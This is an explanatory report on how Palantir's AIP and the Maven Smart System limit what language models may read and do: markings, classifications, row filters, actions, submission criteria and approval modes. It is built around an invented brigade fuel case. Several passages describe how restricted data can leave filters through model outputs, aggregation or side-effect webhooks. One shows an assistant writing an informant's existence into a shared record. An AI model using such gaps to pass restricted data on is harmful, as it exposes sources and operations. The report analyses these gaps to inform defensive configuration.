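# Data access and tool permissions for language models in military software platforms

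## How a language model reaches data and tools inside a military platform

A language model is a program that receives text and returns text. On its own it cannot open a database, look up today's fuel stocks or send an order. For an AI assistant to answer a staff officer's question about a late convoy with current figures, other software must fetch those figures and add them to the text the model receives. That software is the platform, which connects users, data, tools and models and enforces the permissions. Two armies could run the same model but let it read different data, such as only a training manual in one army and every supply record in a theatre of war in the other.

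Such an assistant involves three parties. The developer, such as OpenAI, Google, xAI or Anthropic, trains the model. The integrator builds or runs the platform. The most prominent integrator in the US military is Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to an organisation's records. The military customer supplies the data and the users, and may also own the platform. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a Marine Corps message that describes the Maven Smart System, the main American platform of this kind, as "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software containing the Defense Department's own data.

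Of the three, the developer has the least access to the data. According to Palantir's public documentation page *AIP architecture*, AIP connects to commercial models such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok through infrastructure Palantir manages, and the models' developers do not keep the transmitted data or retrain their models on it. A model that runs inside or behind an integrator's platform in this way is called a hosted model.

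### The Ontology, and an invented case

In Palantir's platforms, a language model normally reaches data through the Ontology rather than through raw database tables. The Ontology is a catalogue of an organisation's objects, the links between them and the actions allowed on them. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, a guide to the company's data platform, Foundry, explains that a table row becomes an object, a column becomes a property of that object, and a relationship between tables becomes a link. An object type is a kind of record, such as a shipment. An action is a predefined change to records that a user or a model may submit, and it goes through only if certain conditions are met.

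In a hypothetical case, a logistics officer at a brigade headquarters is responsible for an engineer battalion that has 40,000 litres of diesel and burns 10,000 a day. A shipment of 60,000 litres due tomorrow will now arrive in six days. The battalion will run out after four, so the officer has to find 20,000 litres elsewhere. The brigade's Ontology holds four object types relevant to the problem.

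| Object type | Some of its properties | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment | cargo, quantity, due date, status | the depot it left, the unit it supplies |
| Depot | location, fuel in stock, fuel already promised | its outgoing shipments |
| Unit | location, fuel on hand, daily consumption | its incoming shipments |
| Threat report | area, date, assessment, intelligence source | depots and units in the area |

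The records differ in sensitivity. Many people may need to know how much diesel a depot holds, but far fewer should see where a threat report came from.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a fuel shipment is late and an officer asks where the battalion can get a replacement in time. The platform builds a much longer text around the question, adding standing instructions from whoever set up the assistant (the builder) and a description of the available tools. Palantir's *Blocks* documents the components of AIP Logic, a no-code environment for creating functions that use language models. It advises builders to state the task first, then describe the data, then explain when to use the tools, and it warns that "an LLM only has access to what you specifically provide."

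The platform adds whatever it has retrieved to the same text. Retrieval is the step in which the platform fetches material from a retrieval source (a data store, a document set or a live feed) for the model to read. In Palantir's chatbots, the material can be documents, object data or the output of a function. For the fuel question, the platform might fetch the record of the late shipment and the linked record of the battalion, which together contain everything needed to work out the 20,000-litre gap.

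But they contain nothing about other depots, so the model first returns a request to use a tool, in this case a search for depots with at least 20,000 litres of diesel not yet promised to someone else. A tool is an operation that the platform lets the model request, such as a search, a calculation or a change to a record. Palantir also lists tools that send commands to its other applications or pause to ask the user a question. The request is only text, laid out so that a program can parse it. Some models have a built-in ability to make these requests, which Palantir calls native tool calling. For other models, the prompt has to explain how to use the tools.

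Models "can only ask to use tools", in Palantir's words. The platform executes each call within the permissions of the user who started the exchange. The query tool covers only the object types that the builder has added to it, and the builder can narrow it further to particular properties. Palantir recommends this narrowing to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but it also reduces what the model reads. An assistant that works under its user's account can therefore search only data that the builder has included and the user may see. If the builder left threat reports out of the query tool, the assistant cannot search them even for a general with clearance to read every one. If the builder included them but an officer may read only half, the search returns only that half. Some automated agents have their own accounts, and this rule does not apply to them.

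Palantir publishes an example similar to the fuel case, a "supply chain helper agent" that searches old emails from distribution centres for problems like the current one and recommends what worked before. Its query tool can search only one object type, the distribution-centre email, and the builder has given it access to the property that holds the email's content. The example is commercial and the company in it is fictional, but a builder in a brigade headquarters would face the same choices.

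In the fuel case, the search finds two depots. The port depot has 80,000 litres to spare and is half a day's drive away, while the rail depot has 50,000 and is a full day away by another road. The platform adds this result to the earlier text and runs the model again on all of it, because a model ordinarily keeps nothing between runs. The model might next output a request for threat reports along both roads, and then one for the calculator, which Palantir supplies because language models can make arithmetic errors. A model run in a loop like this, choosing tools and using the results until the task is done, is an agent.

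Suppose one threat report warns of mines on the port road. If the officer is cleared to see it, the platform includes it in the model's input, and the assistant will probably recommend the rail depot. If not, the platform filters the report out, and the assistant may well recommend the port depot, which is nearer and has more fuel. The advice would then be worse even though the permission worked as designed. Unless the builder arranged for notice of withheld records, neither the text given to the model nor the answer given to the officer would show that a report was missing.

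The exchange usually ends with a written answer. It can also end with a change to the records if the builder has given the model an action to request, such as Palantir's example, "Adjust delivery completion date". Settings determine whether a person must approve such a change first.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the platform where an American officer would be most likely to meet such an assistant, began as a project about drone video. In 2017 Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work signed a memo that set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge of it. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, revising the software in 90-day cycles with at least 21 companies taking part. Google,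 an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir joined shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

For most of that history, the AI in Maven consisted of computer vision models that find and label vehicles or buildings in images. Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through AIP, which CSIS describes as the layer through which Maven uses language models. Claude filled that role until a dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its removal.

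The system has grown quickly. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The most recent official count comes from a September 2026 speech by James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. He said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January and over 100,000 by the time he spoke, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Both figures include people who may only look at the platform's maps, so they don't show how many use the language models. Since October the Marine Corps has been opening accounts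 to all personnel in a long list of commands, on the networks each person is already allowed to use. Outside the United States, Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

The number of older systems Maven has replaced is less certain. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and Maven's main sponsor there, giving a loose estimate of "six, eight, ten." Individual cases are clearer. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army designed Maven's role to include tasks soldiers used to do in older software such as the Command Post Computing Environment. The Marine Corps has replaced older manual methods of operational reporting with ODIN, an application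 inside Maven that is now its official reporting channel, according to Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Announces Full Transition to ODIN Reporting System*.

Each system that joins the platform adds its data. Vincent lists drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply chain status among the data Maven combines, and Stenson also includes weather and troop locations. Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. CSIS attributes that figure to the journalist Katrina Manson and says its industry contacts reported that it had since risen significantly.

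Logistics is the newer and weaker part of the collection. In September 2026, Stanley said that the Pentagon keeps finding further uses for Maven in supply, readiness and budget data, and that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Two weeks later, in remarks about supply chains that Harper quotes, he said, "What we're not good at is understanding the entire data architecture." The invented fuel assistant is therefore close to what officials want from Maven. A real one would need depot and shipment records that someone had already connected and kept up to date, and by Stanley's account much of that work remains.

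### What is public about the military's settings

Palantir documents its commercial product in detail, and Maven probably works in much the same way. The U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025) lists Foundry among Maven's components. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe Maven Agent Studio, for building assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic, for building functions that use language models. The commercial product has an AIP Logic, and had an AIP Agent Studio until Palantir renamed it. The near-identical names suggest that the military and commercial tools are the same software, though Palantir could have altered the military version for classified networks in ways that outsiders cannot see.

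Probasco, who watched one of Maven's development exercises, writes that the system can restrict data and change the screen display according to a user's role or clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. The U.S. Marine Corps announcement opened Maven to personnel who already had an account on the military's secret-level network and required manual review of each request for a Maven account. Both sources describe rules for people's access, and neither sets out what a language model may read or do on a person's behalf.

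The settings that would answer that question are mostly secret: which object types an assistant in Maven can query, which actions it can request, which intelligence feeds it draws on, and for whom. The secrecy is partly deliberate, since a list of connected sources would be useful to an enemy. Probasco left out the details of the system as inappropriate to publish while it is in operation. Albon noted that in 2024 Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, would not confirm to reporters even which military assets Maven connects to. The Pentagon office now responsible for Maven may be publishing less than it used to. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Within two weeks, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered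 rebrand* (2026), outside experts were urging it to give the public the kind of information it had supplied under its old name.

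## What the model may read, and what happens to the data afterwards

In the fuel case, the assistant could recommend the wrong depot because the platform withheld a report about mines. The platform can also disclose too much. Suppose an officer cleared to read the report asks about the convoy. The model reads the report on the officer's behalf, and its contents end up in a record that half the brigade can open. Palantir's platform tightly controls what a model can read, but only some of those controls still apply once the model has read the data.

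All of them depend on retrieval, which gives the model a few records anew for each request. If someone trained a model on the same records, the platform could no longer withhold a single report from a particular user. Fortune (2026) warns that an outsider with the right prompts could extract any confidential file a model had been trained on.

### Three limits on reading

A model can read a record only if the user has permission to see it, the builder has given the model access to it, and an administrator's policy on markings allows the request.

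Palantir's *Access control propagation* divides the user's permissions into mandatory and discretionary controls. A mandatory control is a restriction that the platform enforces whatever the user's role, and it also applies to data derived from the restricted data. One example is a marking, a label that limits access to people with the matching authorisation. A discretionary control is a grant or filter for particular users on particular resources, and it stops applying once someone has read the data. Examples include restricted views, which are tables that show each user only certain rows, and object and property security policies, which limit the Ontology records and properties each user can see.

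In the brigade, an administrator might put a marking called Intelligence on the threat reports and add a filter so that officers see only the reports for their own area. An officer would have to satisfy both to read a report. According to Palantir's *Markings*, a marking restricts access but doesn't grant it, so the officer would also need a role on the project that contains the reports.

Some users are allowed to see only part of a record. Palantir's *Mandatory control properties* describes objects whose properties come from several data sources, each with its own marking. A user who lacks one of the markings sees the properties from that source as null (empty). An officer might see a threat report with its area and date but a blank where the intelligence source should be. If the model receives the record with the same blank, its answer could wrongly describe the source as unknown rather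 than withheld.

Since June 2026, administrators have been able to check such settings by choosing a user and an object and seeing which properties that user can view (Palantir, *Announcements*, 2026). This would confirm that a driver cannot see the intelligence source, but it would not show where that information might go after an authorised officer's assistant had read it.

The builder limits what the model can query by listing object types and properties in the query tool, which Palantir's *Tools* calls the object query tool. The model can use this tool to search records, follow links between them and add them up. Leaving threat reports out of the tool may not be enough to keep them from the model, because a builder can also give the model functions, which are small programs that run in the platform, and a function may read other object types. If a function called "assess route" reads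 the threat reports and returns a risk score, the score gives the model some information about the reports without a query. The function reads only what the user may see, so an uncleared officer can't use it to learn about the reports. But a builder who wants to keep a whole subject away from the model has to check the functions too.

The administrator's policy on markings is the newest of these limits. An October 2026 entry in Palantir's *Announcements* (2026) introduced a setting that either lets AIP's models receive any data or restricts them to an allowlist of approved markings. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, the administrators of a customer's installation control this setting. Data with no marking always passes, so the policy does not protect sensitive data that no one has marked.

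One allowlist covers every model family that Palantir supplies, so an administrator cannot use it to give Claude less data than Gemini. Only registered models, which customers connect themselves, can have their own policies. These may be commercial models under the customer's own account, or models on the customer's own hardware, even on a network cut off from the internet. A registered model follows the general policy unless it has its own, which "completely replaces" the general one, according to Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP*.

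The replacement may be looser. If the general list approves only logistics markings, an administrator can still let a registered model receive any data. An army might have good reason to do this, since it could trust a model on its own servers with intelligence that it would not send to a commercial cloud. But if the army later tightens the general list, the registered model keeps its old policy until someone changes that too.

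Military networks add a coarser restriction, because a model can't read anything on a network where it is unavailable. The Defense Department grades cloud systems by impact level, with higher levels for more sensitive data. In October 2026, Palantir offered Google's Gemini 4 Argon on US government installations up to Impact Level 5, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 only up to Level 4. It is not public whether Maven has the marking allowlist, or what would be on it.

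### Ten records

Palantir documents these limits separately, so their combined effect has to be inferred. In an invented example with ten records, the officer may see records 1 to 8, and the builder's tools expose records 3 to 10. Records 5 and 6 carry the Intelligence marking, which the administrator has left off the allowlist. If the model can read only the records that pass all three limits, it can read 3, 4, 7 and 8.

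That answer holds only if the officer logs in to a session without the Intelligence marking. Palantir says that AIP checks every mandatory marking available in the user's session, not just those on the data that would go to the model. If the session includes the Intelligence marking, AIP blocks the whole request, even if the question was only about record 3.

To get an answer, the officer has to switch to a scoped session, in which a user works with a subset of their markings. In a session without the Intelligence marking, neither the officer nor the model can see records 5 and 6.

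| Officer's session | Administrator's policy | Records the model can read |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the Intelligence marking | Allowlist without Intelligence | None |
| Scoped to leave out Intelligence | Allowlist without Intelligence | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Includes the Intelligence marking | Any data | 3 to 8 |

Under an allowlist, the model can read records that are both visible in the session and exposed by the tools, provided that every mandatory marking available in the session is on the allowlist. If any of those markings is not on the allowlist, the model can read nothing.

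This rule is blunt, but it means AIP does not have to do the difficult work of tracing which records influenced a prompt, because a session that passes the check cannot open any record with a forbidden marking. A user with no markings, such as a driver, always passes. The inconvenience falls mostly on people with a lot of access. For example, a general who holds a marking for an unrelated programme has to change session before asking about diesel. An administrator who receives enough complaints from such users might well decide to allow any data.

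The rule also relies on scoped sessions, which are off by default. An administrator must define each session, and only users who hold all of its markings can choose it. Palantir's *Configure scoped sessions* describes them as a way to reduce accidental mixing of work for different purposes. Administrators can let some users, typically other administrators and support staff, skip scoped sessions and keep all their markings. Under an allowlist, AIP is most likely to be blocked for these users.

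Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, instead lets an administrator cap an agent's privileges through *Restricted Session Scope for agents*. The user still has full permissions when no agent is active. With such a cap, the officer could read records 5 and 6 and then, in the same session, start an agent that could not read them.

### Classification markings

A user must have every ordinary marking on a resource to open it. Government secrecy labels are more complicated because they may combine a level, such as Secret, with a list of countries that may receive the data. A reader needs to belong to only one of those countries. Palantir handles such labels with classification-based access controls, a form of mandatory control. These controls are off by default, and customers need Palantir's help to configure them because institutions label data differently (Palantir's *Classification-based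 Access Controls*).

A classification can contain markings from several categories. Each category is either conjunctive, so that a user must hold all of its markings on the data, or disjunctive, so that any one of them is enough. The user must satisfy every category. If Cₖ is the set of markings from category k on the data and U is the set the user holds, the user may read the data only if, for every category k in the classification,

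- Cₖ ⊆ U, where k is conjunctive;
- Cₖ ∩ U ≠ ∅, where k is disjunctive.

Levels of secrecy fit this rule if a person cleared for Top Secret also counts as holding Secret and everything below it.

Palantir illustrates the rule with two users and a disjunctive category called RELEASE TO. Martha Washington holds the markings GBR and CAN, for Britain and Canada, and John Adams holds only GBR. Both can read data labelled GBR, CAN, because each holds at least one of those markings. If the category were conjunctive, only Washington could read it. Adding a marking to data therefore narrows the audience in a conjunctive category and widens it in a disjunctive one, so a builder who confused the two could release data to people who were meant to be excluded.

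If a threat report is Secret and labelled GBR, CAN, and Adams has clearance only for Confidential, the level below, he satisfies the country category but not the level. Neither he nor an assistant working under his account can read the report.

A dataset built from other datasets inherits their classifications. The platform combines the classifications of all the inputs with any that a person has set on the new file, and the result is at least as strict as each of them. Suppose an engineer joins a Confidential table of fuel stocks to a Secret table of threat reports to make a route-planning table. The whole new table is Secret, including the rows about depots nowhere near a threat. An officer with Confidential clearance cannot read any of it, but can still read the original fuel table. Builders can instead label objects one by one, which takes more work.

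The same principle should govern lists of countries, though Palantir gives no example. Suppose the engineer merges a report released to GBR and CAN with another released only to GBR. Combining the two lists would release the merged data to both countries, and a Canadian officer could read the report meant only for GBR. The merged data has to be released only to GBR to stay as strict as both inputs.

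Inherited classifications have side effects. A user who satisfies the classification of a file but not that of the data inside it can still see the file's name, description and column headings. The name alone would give away the main point of a table called "Mines on port road". Projects, which Palantir's customers use to organise their files, can also have a maximum classification. If a dataset inherits a higher classification, the platform keeps the data protected but does not rebuild the dataset until someone resolves the conflict. Until then, an assistant that relies on the dataset might use old fuel figures.

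The clearance-based restrictions that Probasco reported in Maven would fit this design, but the categories used there are not public. The October announcement also does not make clear whether the AIP allowlist covers classification markings. It refers to "mandatory markings", a term Palantir uses elsewhere for something separate from classifications. If the allowlist excludes classification markings, an administrator could not use it to keep Secret data from a model.

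### Where the filters stop

Markings and classifications pass to derived data, but row and column filters do not. Palantir's *AIP Logic* describes the filters as "read-time enforcement only". They keep the model from reading anything the user may not see, but do not restrict what it writes afterwards. Once the platform has returned a row, the row carries no tag that later software could use to apply the filter again.

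Palantir lists the ways in which data can leave a filter behind. The examples from the brigade are invented.

| Route | What happens to the filter | In the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Function result | The function reads under the user's permissions, but its answer carries no filter | A risk score based on restricted reports appears on a shared screen |
| Action edit | The rules of the record that receives the edit take over | A remark about mines goes into a shipment record |
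| Model context | The model can summarise or rephrase the data in any of its outputs | The assistant drafts a message to drivers |
| Outside application | The application can store or forward what it receives | A convoy-tracking app keeps threat reports in its log |
| Data pipeline | The rules of the destination take over | A nightly job copies reports into a new object type |
| Export | The file leaves the platform with no filter | An officer downloads a spreadsheet and emails it |

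In these examples, everyone who first reads a record has permission to do so. The officer who exports the spreadsheet was entitled to see its rows, but the people who receive it may not be. Palantir says openly that an application that respects its security model guarantees that users read only what they are authorised to read, but not that the data stays under the same policy afterwards. A buyer who heard only that AIP respects user permissions could easily assume that it guaranteed both.

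Newer features have created more ways for data to leave the platform. In November 2026 Palantir announced that some OpenAI models in AIP could search the public web if an administrator enabled it. A model that had just read a threat report could include a place name from the report in a search query, which would send the name outside the platform.

Programmers can also connect outside coding assistants to Palantir's tools from their own computers, once an administrator has enabled the connection. Palantir's *Data governance* warns that the results go to the company behind the assistant, such as Anthropic for Claude Code, under whatever contract the customer has with it. *AIP security and privacy* says that model providers keep no data, but that assurance covers the models that AIP itself uses.

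Mandatory controls close some of these routes. If the threat reports carry a marking, any dataset built from them inherits it, and even the dataset's owner cannot remove it without a special permission. Where data needs both kinds of control, Palantir recommends putting a marking on the underlying table and a filter on top. The filter then controls which rows each officer sees, while the marking protects the data in any tables built from it. The marking also protects the data if someone creates a second view of the same table with a looser filter.

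But markings are harder to manage. A person either holds one or doesn't, and a new marking immediately applies to everything derived from the marked data. A brigade that marked its depot table to protect a few sensitive rows could lock its own drivers out of the fuel figures. Markings also sometimes need to be removed. Palantir gives the example of a bank whose compliance team audits two other departments and then removes their markings from its report. An intelligence officer might likewise remove the sources from a threat report so that drivers can read the rest, but whether the report was safe to share would then depend on how carefully the officer had edited it.

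Configuration mistakes can also expose data that a marking should protect. Builders test changes on a branch, a separate working copy of part of the platform. In July 2026 Palantir extended branches to restricted views and warned that if the markings on a branch differ from those on the live version, previously restricted data can become visible (Palantir's *Announcements* (2026)).

Another approach is to limit outputs directly. Since October 2025, analysts have been able to run their own code on restricted views in a mode that limits what they can publish. They can still publish dashboards that show each viewer only the data that viewer may see (Palantir). For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to withhold the tools that write to shared records.

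### A threat report in a shipment record

Suppose the threat report on the port road says that an informant in a nearby village saw someone laying mines near the bridge. A filter limits the report to intelligence and operations staff. The officer works in operations, so the model can read the report. The model recommends the rail depot, and the officer tells it to note the reason for the change. The model uses an action to add a remark to the shipment record: "Rerouted, village informant reports mines near bridge." Everyone who handles the shipment, including hired civilian drivers, can open that record.

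The drivers now know that someone in the village is informing. No control has failed, since the officer was allowed to read the report and the drivers are allowed to read the shipment record. This is the outcome one would expect from Palantir's account of filters.

If the report also carries the Intelligence marking, which the drivers do not hold but the model is allowed to receive, the drivers cannot open the report or any table built from it. It is much less clear whether they can still read the remark.

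Some of Palantir's statements suggest that users without the marking on the threat reports could not read the sentence the model wrote in the shipment table. Palantir promises that no derived artefact can expose data to a user who lacks the required marking. It recommends mandatory controls when protection has to extend to "model outputs", and gives the same advice about changes to records that a model composes. But the mechanism it documents in detail passes markings along the recorded dependencies of one dataset on another, at the level of individual transactions, or batches of changes (Palantir's *Manage markings*). The shipment table was not built from the threat reports. A model read the reports and typed a sentence into the table, so this mechanism may not carry the marking across.

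Palantir lets a builder give an object type a property that holds each object's marking or classification. When an action creates an object, the platform protects it according to the value the action supplies (Palantir). The builder, the user or the model therefore has to make sure the value is right.

The platform does check the value. According to Palantir, a classification may not exceed the maximum for its data source, and a marking must be on an approved list. But Palantir describes no minimum based on what the model had read. An object's list of markings can even be empty, in which case everyone passes the marking check. If the brigade had capped its shipment records at Confidential, the platform would reject a new record correctly labelled Secret and accept the same text labelled Confidential.

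AIP may attach markings to a model's writing in a way Palantir has not described. A customer could test this with a dummy report. An administrator would mark the report, have the model summarise it in an unmarked record, and then try to open that record from an account without the marking.

A builder can avoid depending on the result. Because each data source can have its own marking, the builder could keep a shipment's cargo and due date in one source and its security remarks in another. Drivers would then see the shipment with the remarks left blank. The builder could also require a person to approve each change, though a hurried officer might overlook the dangerous word, "informant."

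### Secrets made of harmless records

The remark about the informant came from a restricted report, so there was a correct label to copy. When several records are harmless separately but reveal a secret together, there may be no correct label to copy.

Suppose none of the brigade's shipment records is classified above Confidential. Three of them each show 60,000 litres of diesel due at the rail depot on Thursday, and a fourth shows bridging equipment for the engineer battalion. At the battalion's usual consumption, the three loads would last eighteen days. Anyone who put these facts together would suspect that the brigade was about to cross a river.

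The object query tool is well suited to putting them together, because it can follow the links from a depot to its shipments and add up the quantities. Few people with the same access would bother to do this by hand, but a model might do it in seconds, without being asked, while answering a routine question about storage space.

Inherited classification would not catch this. A table built entirely from Confidential records inherits a Confidential label, whatever the combination reveals. Someone who notices the problem can set a higher classification on the new file, but an answer in a chat window may not produce a file to classify.

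Palantir acknowledges the danger with the example of a hypothetical hospital that removes names from its patient data but still restricts access, because someone might combine the data with other files and identify the patients. In another example, each money-laundering investigation has its own marking so that data from different cases does not mix. An investigator may hold several markings, and scoped sessions can keep those cases apart while the investigator works.

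A brigade could separate its records in the same way, with one marking for shipments and another for units. But an assistant would need both to answer the fuel question, because it could not work out that the battalion was 20,000 litres short without seeing the battalion's consumption alongside its late shipment. In Fortune, an expert named Harding described a similar problem with training models on secret files: "You don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job."

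Ordinary records can also reveal what a restricted one contains. The drivers aren't allowed to read the report about mines, but if they can see that every convoy since Tuesday has avoided the port road, they can guess why. If a driver asked a model why the convoys were taking a longer route, it could make the same guess from the convoy records without access to the report. Permissions on the report can't prevent this.

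Much of the assistant's value to a planner working on the river crossing is that it can connect scattered records. The danger is that people who have no part in the operation could be given the same ability. A builder could reduce this risk by limiting each assistant to one unit's shipments or by hiding the delivery dates. Hiding the dates would make it harder to infer that a river crossing is planned for Thursday, but it would also prevent the assistant from telling the officer whether the diesel will arrive before the battalion runs out.

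## What the model may do

Permission to read determines which records the platform will put into a model's input, while permission to act determines what changes the platform will make, and what messages it will send to people or other systems, at the model's request. A user can have one without the other. Every driver in the brigade may need to read the shipment records, but only a few officers should be able to redirect a load. Some users can create objects they cannot view, according to Palantir's *Permissions*. For example, a driver who spots mines could file a threat report through a form and then be unable to open it.

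If the assistant wrongly recommends the port depot, the officer can still question the advice, but if the assistant can also change the shipment, a tanker may be on the mined road before anyone questions the decision.

### The tools a builder can add

The object query tool only reads. Most of the other tools in Palantir's chatbots can change something.

Actions can change the most, because one action can combine several steps. Palantir's *Explore other action types* lists creating, editing, deleting and linking objects, running a function, notifying people, calling an outside system and starting a rebuild of a dataset. The model cannot invent new kinds of change, because only members of an administrators' group can define an action, according to Palantir's *Use actions in Workshop*. The model chooses among the actions the builder has added and fills in the parameters each one leaves open.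 An administrator can leave very few open. For example, an action called "Mark as delayed" could always set the status to Delayed, so that the model chose only the shipment.

When a builder adds a function, the assistant by default uses its latest published version, so a programmer who rewrites "assess route" changes every assistant that relies on it. Actions that run functions instead keep the version the administrator selected, unless someone turns on automatic upgrades. The Palantir forum post *Agentic Workflows in Foundry* points out that an agent packaged as a function can trigger actions while it runs, and that its result may not include a record of them.

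The remaining tools affect the user's screen or the conversation. One updates an application variable, which is a value the surrounding application keeps, such as the selected depot. A model could use it to switch the officer's dashboard to another depot. A command operates another Palantir application the user has open. Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Chatbot Studio* gives the example of moving a map to a particular location. A request for clarification pauses the exchange so that the user can answer a question, such as which of two battalions they meant.

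Builders can't combine these tools freely. Native tool calling is the faster mode and lets a model request several tools at once, including actions that can edit records, but Palantir does not support commands or requests for clarification in that mode.

### How the platform checks an action

Suppose the officer asks the assistant to get 20,000 litres of fuel from the rail depot while the original load is late. An administrator has defined an action called "Reroute shipment" with three parameters: the late shipment, the new depot and the quantity. The action records that the new depot will send that part of the load, and adds the quantity to the fuel already committed from that depot.

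The platform first checks that the officer submitting the action can view the object types it edits and the data sources behind them. This action edits shipments and depots, so an officer who can view only shipments cannot submit it.

Next come the submission criteria, the logical conditions that must be true before anyone can submit the action. In Palantir's *Submission criteria*, each condition compares two values, and it starts either from the current user or from one of the action's parameters. The administrator might set three conditions:

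- the submitter's groups include Logistics;
- the shipment's status is Delayed;
- the depot's status is Open.

For a user u, a shipment s and a depot d, the platform accepts the action only if

Logistics ∈ groups(u) ∧ status(s) = Delayed ∧ status(d) = Open.

An administrator can also nest conditions so that at least one must be true, or so that all must be false. Here, all three must be true. In the hypothetical example below, a logistics officer submits the action twice, and the port depot has closed for repairs.

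| Condition | Rail depot | Port depot |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter belongs to Logistics | True | True |
| Shipment is delayed | True | True |
| Depot is open | True | False |
| Result | The platform goes ahead | The platform changes nothing and sends nothing |

When the action fails, the officer sees a message that the administrator wrote for that condition, such as "This depot is closed."

The criteria block only the problems that someone wrote a condition for. If the port depot were open, the action would pass all three conditions even with mines on the road. A request for 60,000 litres from the rail depot would pass too, although the depot has only 50,000 to spare. The administrator could fix this with a fourth condition that compares the quantity with the depot's spare fuel. A condition for the mines would be harder to write, because the warning is in a different record that the officer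 may not be allowed to see. The platform also checks only the depot's record, so if the depot closed an hour ago and nobody has updated its status, the action passes.

The rail depot may keep its own ordering system outside Palantir's platform. Once the criteria pass, an action can reach that system through a webhook, a request that one program sends to another. According to Palantir's *Webhooks*, one of the two kinds, the writeback webhook, runs before the edits, and if it fails, the platform shows an error and changes nothing. But the depot's system may accept the order and the edit may then fail, which would leave a loaded tanker with no matching shipment record.

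The other kind of webhook runs after the edits, as a side effect. Palantir's *Side effects* uses this term for the notifications and webhooks that send data out of the platform when someone applies an action. If a side-effect webhook fails, the user isn't told, and may already have seen a success message. The officer could believe fuel was on its way when the depot had never received the order. A writeback webhook would be safer here, but an action can have only one. If the depot and a trucking company use separate systems, one of them has to receive its order through a side-effect webhook.

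The platform sends notifications after the edits but composes them from the records as they stood before. A notice that quoted the rail depot's spare fuel would give its commander the old figure of 50,000 litres instead of the correct 30,000. The platform also withholds a notice from anyone who lacks access to some of the data in it, though the edit may still go through. If the notice mentioned the threat report, depot staff without access to that report would not be notified of the new order.

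### Why read access can be enough

By default, new object types in Palantir's platform accept edits only through actions. Under this setting, a user who submits an action needs only read access to the records it edits. If users can also edit records directly or through forms, they need edit permission on the dataset that stores the changes, which lets them view everything in it. An officer correcting one shipment could then see all of them. Palantir therefore recommends allowing edits only through actions.

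The drawback is that the submission criteria become the main thing stopping people who can read data from changing it. If the administrator forgot the condition about the Logistics group, any driver who could read the shipment and depot records could move the brigade's fuel. An assistant working for the driver could too, if its builder had given it the action.

Criteria are also set on an individual action, not on the records it edits. Strict criteria on "Reroute shipment" do little good if an older action, "Edit shipment", still lets anyone change the depot. Palantir warns that the page for configuring an action does not show the permissions on the object types it affects, and leaves the administrator to check them. A driver might never come across the older action, but if a builder has added it to an assistant, the platform describes it to the model in every exchange.

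### Automatic, confirmed and staged execution

An action can pass every check without anyone having looked at it. Whether a person looks depends on another setting.

Under automatic execution, the platform applies the action as soon as the model requests it and the checks pass. Under confirmation, the user has to agree first. According to a reply in the Palantir forum thread *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, the model fills in the fields and the user can change them before confirming. By default, the user must also approve commands, but the builder can switch this off.

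Confirmation needs a user who is present, but an automation, which runs when a record appears or changes, may have no user waiting for it. For automations, Palantir offers staging, which holds each edit as a proposal until a reviewer accepts it. Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate* says that the reviewer can see the reason for the proposal, a preview of the change and a log of the model's steps. Palantir advises customers to choose automatic execution only if an action's purpose, likely impact and "recovery path" justify it, and to stage anything consequential or ambiguous.

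With staging, open proposals stay visible for only 24 hours, and only to the user who created the automation. If a sergeant built the brigade's fuel automation and then went on leave, nobody else could see its proposals.

The name is also easy to confuse with "staged writes", a trial feature that involves no reviewer. Palantir's *Staged writes in AIP Logic* describes it as a way for a function to keep its edits in temporary storage and apply them together when it finishes. The feature also lets a function apply actions that run further functions, which make their own edits. A reviewer who accepts one action may therefore also be accepting edits made by functions several steps down the chain.

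In the brigade, an administrator might let the assistant add routine remarks automatically, require confirmation for rerouting, and stage an overnight plan to move fuel between depots. Which of Maven's actions run automatically is not public. After conversations with Palantir's representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan wrote in *Special Report* that the software behind Maven can automate parts of targeting until a person approves the target and the system passes it to a weapon. In one example, the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said the platform could adapt to however much the military wanted to automate, within the law. These accounts don't show that a language model requested the steps, but they show how much can depend on one person's approval.

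### Whether human approval makes tool access safe

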